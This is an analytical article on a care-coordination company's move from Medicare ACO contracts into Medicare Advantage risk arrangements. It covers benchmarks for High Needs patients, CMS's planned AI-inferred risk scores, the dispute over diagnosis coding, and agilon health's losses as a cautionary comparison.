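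Small practices may also need Pearl a little less, because some could form their own ACO more easily. A renewing ACO must have 5,000 patients, but one whose providers are mostly new to ACOs can start with 1,000 and grow to 5,000 by 2031. Three practices with 360 Medicare patients each would be enough to start one, though they would still have to provide a financial guarantee and be able to absorb a bad year's losses.

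ACOs must pass at least 1% of their potential losses to their practices, which is only $57,600 of a $5.76 million loss. The ACO alone owes the money to CMS, so Pearl could keep protecting its practices from nearly all losses.

A Global ACO can also choose "total care capitation", in which CMS pays it a monthly sum for all the care its own providers deliver. The ACO then pays those providers under terms it has negotiated. This is similar to what an insurer does, and Pearl would need much of the same expertise to work in Medicare Advantage.

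Barr (2026) argues in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the systems to manage it. This should increase demand for companies like Pearl, but it also means that some of the practices looking for a partner are likely to lose money.

### Patients with high needs

LEAD gives very sick patients their own benchmark in every ACO, whereas REACH had a separate type of ACO for them. A patient can qualify through impaired mobility, signs of frailty, a very high risk score or at least 45 days in a skilled nursing facility within a year. Someone with a moderately high score qualifies after two unplanned hospital admissions in 12 months.

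CMS checks every quarter and backdates the change to the start of the year, or to the date the patient joined the ACO, if later. CMS also bases these patients' risk scores on diagnoses from the current year instead of the previous one. If a healthy patient has a severe stroke in March, the ACO's target can therefore rise in the same year as the patient's bills.

In one of CMS's worked examples, average spending is $1,000 a month for an ordinary patient and $3,500 for a High Needs patient. Pearl's software could help practices find patients who qualify as High Needs and make sure their claims show it. That would give sick patients a fairer spending target, but it would also reward thorough paperwork. CMS limits the gain by letting the average High Needs risk score rise or fall by no more than 4% from its 2026 level, and other scores by no more than 3%.

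CMS is developing an "AI-inferred" risk model that relies less on the diagnoses doctors record. In 2028, ACOs will see the new scores, but the scores will not affect their payments. If the tests go well, the model will supply a third of the score for most patients in 2029, two-thirds in 2030 and all of it from 2031. CMS has not explained how the model will infer a patient's health.

Pearl welcomed the change because it would remove administrative work, but noted that the approach has no actuarial precedent in Medicare's ACO programmes. It should benefit companies that are good at preventing hospital stays and hurt those that depend on better coding.

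### How Medicare Advantage differs from an ACO

Kopko told Fierce Healthcare that Pearl is entering Medicare Advantage because enrolment is growing and Pearl's customers want to use the same software for all their Medicare patients. The second reason is convincing, because more than half of people with full Medicare coverage are in private plans, and ACO contracts don't cover them.

It is unclear how far Pearl has expanded into Medicare Advantage. AlleyWatch wrote in July that Pearl's tools "now extend" to the program, while Kopko described the company as entering the market. Pearl has not named an insurer that has given it a risk contract.

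A Medicare Advantage insurer can pass part of its monthly payment from CMS, and the duty to cover medical costs, to a group of doctors or a company that works with them. Suppose CMS pays $1,200 a month for each of 10,000 members, or $144 million a year. The insurer keeps 15% for its own costs and profit and passes the remaining $122.4 million to a doctors' group. The group gains $4.4 million if care costs $118 million and loses $5.6 million if it costs $128 million.

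These percentages are invented, and real contracts vary widely. Some give doctors only a bonus when costs are low, with no liability for losses.

| | ACO | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | CMS publishes the rules | Each insurer negotiates its own |
| Claims data | One source, CMS | A separate feed from each insurer |
| Prior authorization | Uncommon | Common |
| Quality | CMS scores the ACO | CMS gives the insurer's contract a star rating |
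| Choice of doctor | Any who accepts Medicare | Usually a network |

A practice may have contracts with five insurers, each with its own data format, delays and list of members. Kopko presumably meant this when he said that Medicare Advantage requires "deeper claims integration". If one insurer sends its claims three months late, Pearl could be losing money on that contract without knowing it.

Prior authorization means the insurer must approve a service before paying for it. It can prevent waste, but it takes up doctors' time and can delay needed care. An insurer may delegate these decisions to the group that bears the financial risk. If that group were Pearl, it would have a say in refusing care, which it does not have in an ACO.

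Star ratings run from one to five, and insurers earn bonus payments at four or more. Insurers therefore reward practices for tasks such as cancer screening and making sure patients take their medicines. Pearl's REACH contracts put more weight on hospital use, so Pearl would have to add many measures to its software.

Minemyer (2026), in *Focus on HMOs, C-SNPs*, highlights two types of plan in insurers' offerings for 2027: HMOs, which generally limit members to a network, and C-SNPs, which are for people with particular chronic illnesses. Both should suit a company that coordinates care, because costs are easier to manage when patients stay within one group of doctors.

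### The dispute over diagnosis coding

Kopko also told Fierce Healthcare that Medicare Advantage requires "stronger risk adjustment support". The payment to the insurer rises when doctors record more illnesses, as an ACO's benchmark does. In the example above, a 1% rise in the average risk score brings the insurer another $1.44 million a year, and the group's 85% share of that is $1.22 million.

In Traditional Medicare, most doctors earn the same fee for a visit whether they record two illnesses or six. The same person therefore tends to have more illnesses on record after joining a private plan. The law requires CMS to cut Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9% to allow for this, but MedPAC estimated in 2025 that the cut was too small and that the remaining difference would cost Medicare about $40 billion that year. MedPAC put the total extra cost of private plans at $84 billion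 and attributed most of the rest to plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict. Its estimate of the total for 2026 was lower, at about $76 billion.

Insurers reply that doctors in Traditional Medicare record too few diagnoses, and that finding an untreated illness is good care. They also dispute MedPAC's method of comparing the two groups and point to the extra benefits that private plans offer.

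The insurers have a point about incomplete records, but it answers the charge of fraud better than the charge of overpayment. CMS bases the payment for each diagnosis on spending in Traditional Medicare, where doctors leave some illnesses unrecorded. If private plans record every illness and CMS pays them at those rates, Medicare spends more than it would have spent on the same people in Traditional Medicare, even if every diagnosis is correct.

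CMS has tightened the rules. The V28 risk model took full effect for private plans in 2026. In 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible Medicare Advantage contract each year. However, a federal court in Texas later struck down a 2023 rule that let CMS apply the errors found in a sample to a whole contract. In January 2026 CMS also proposed that, starting in 2027, it would stop counting diagnoses that come only from a review of a patient's chart and have no link to a recorded visit.

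Organisations that employ or advise doctors also face legal risk. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits. Pearl could reduce this risk by having its software flag doubtful diagnoses for removal as readily as it suggests missing ones.

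### What happened to agilon health

The closest publicly traded comparison for a move into full risk is agilon health, which partners with doctors' groups and takes responsibility for the cost of caring for their Medicare Advantage patients. It lost $260 million in 2024 on revenue of about $6.1 billion.

In August 2025 agilon withdrew its forecast for the year, its chief executive left, and its share price fell by about half in a day. In the third quarter agilon lost another $110 million. Its medical costs exceeded the money it received for care by $57 million, or about 4% of revenue, before it paid for most of its staff and software.

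The company blamed higher medical costs and lower risk-adjustment income than it had expected. Both are hard for a partner to control, and the partner may learn about them late because it depends on insurers for data. agilon had these problems even though its yearly revenue was larger than Pearl's entire medical spend.

UnitedHealth had similar trouble in 2025. It owns Optum Health, one of the largest businesses that take on risk for Medicare Advantage patients. UnitedHealth suspended its profit forecast that May and later named medical costs and the V28 model among the causes. Privia Health, which relies less on full-risk contracts, stayed profitable in the first nine months of 2025. Three companies are too few to prove that the type of contract made the difference, but the pattern gives Pearl a reason to be careful.

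Pearl's exposure to this danger depends on what its "new risk offerings" turn out to be. If it only sells software to practices with Medicare Advantage patients, or takes a share of savings without covering losses, a year like agilon's would do it little harm. If it took full risk for 50,000 members, at the payments in the example above, it would receive $612 million a year for their care. A shortfall of 4% would then cost it $24.5 million, about half of the equity it raised in July.

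Pearl could start with contracts that don't make it liable for losses, and accept more risk once it has a year or two of each insurer's data. It would earn less at first, and some insurers might prefer a partner willing to take full risk immediately. But Pearl would find out whether its software works for the insurers' patients before it had to pay for their hospital stays.
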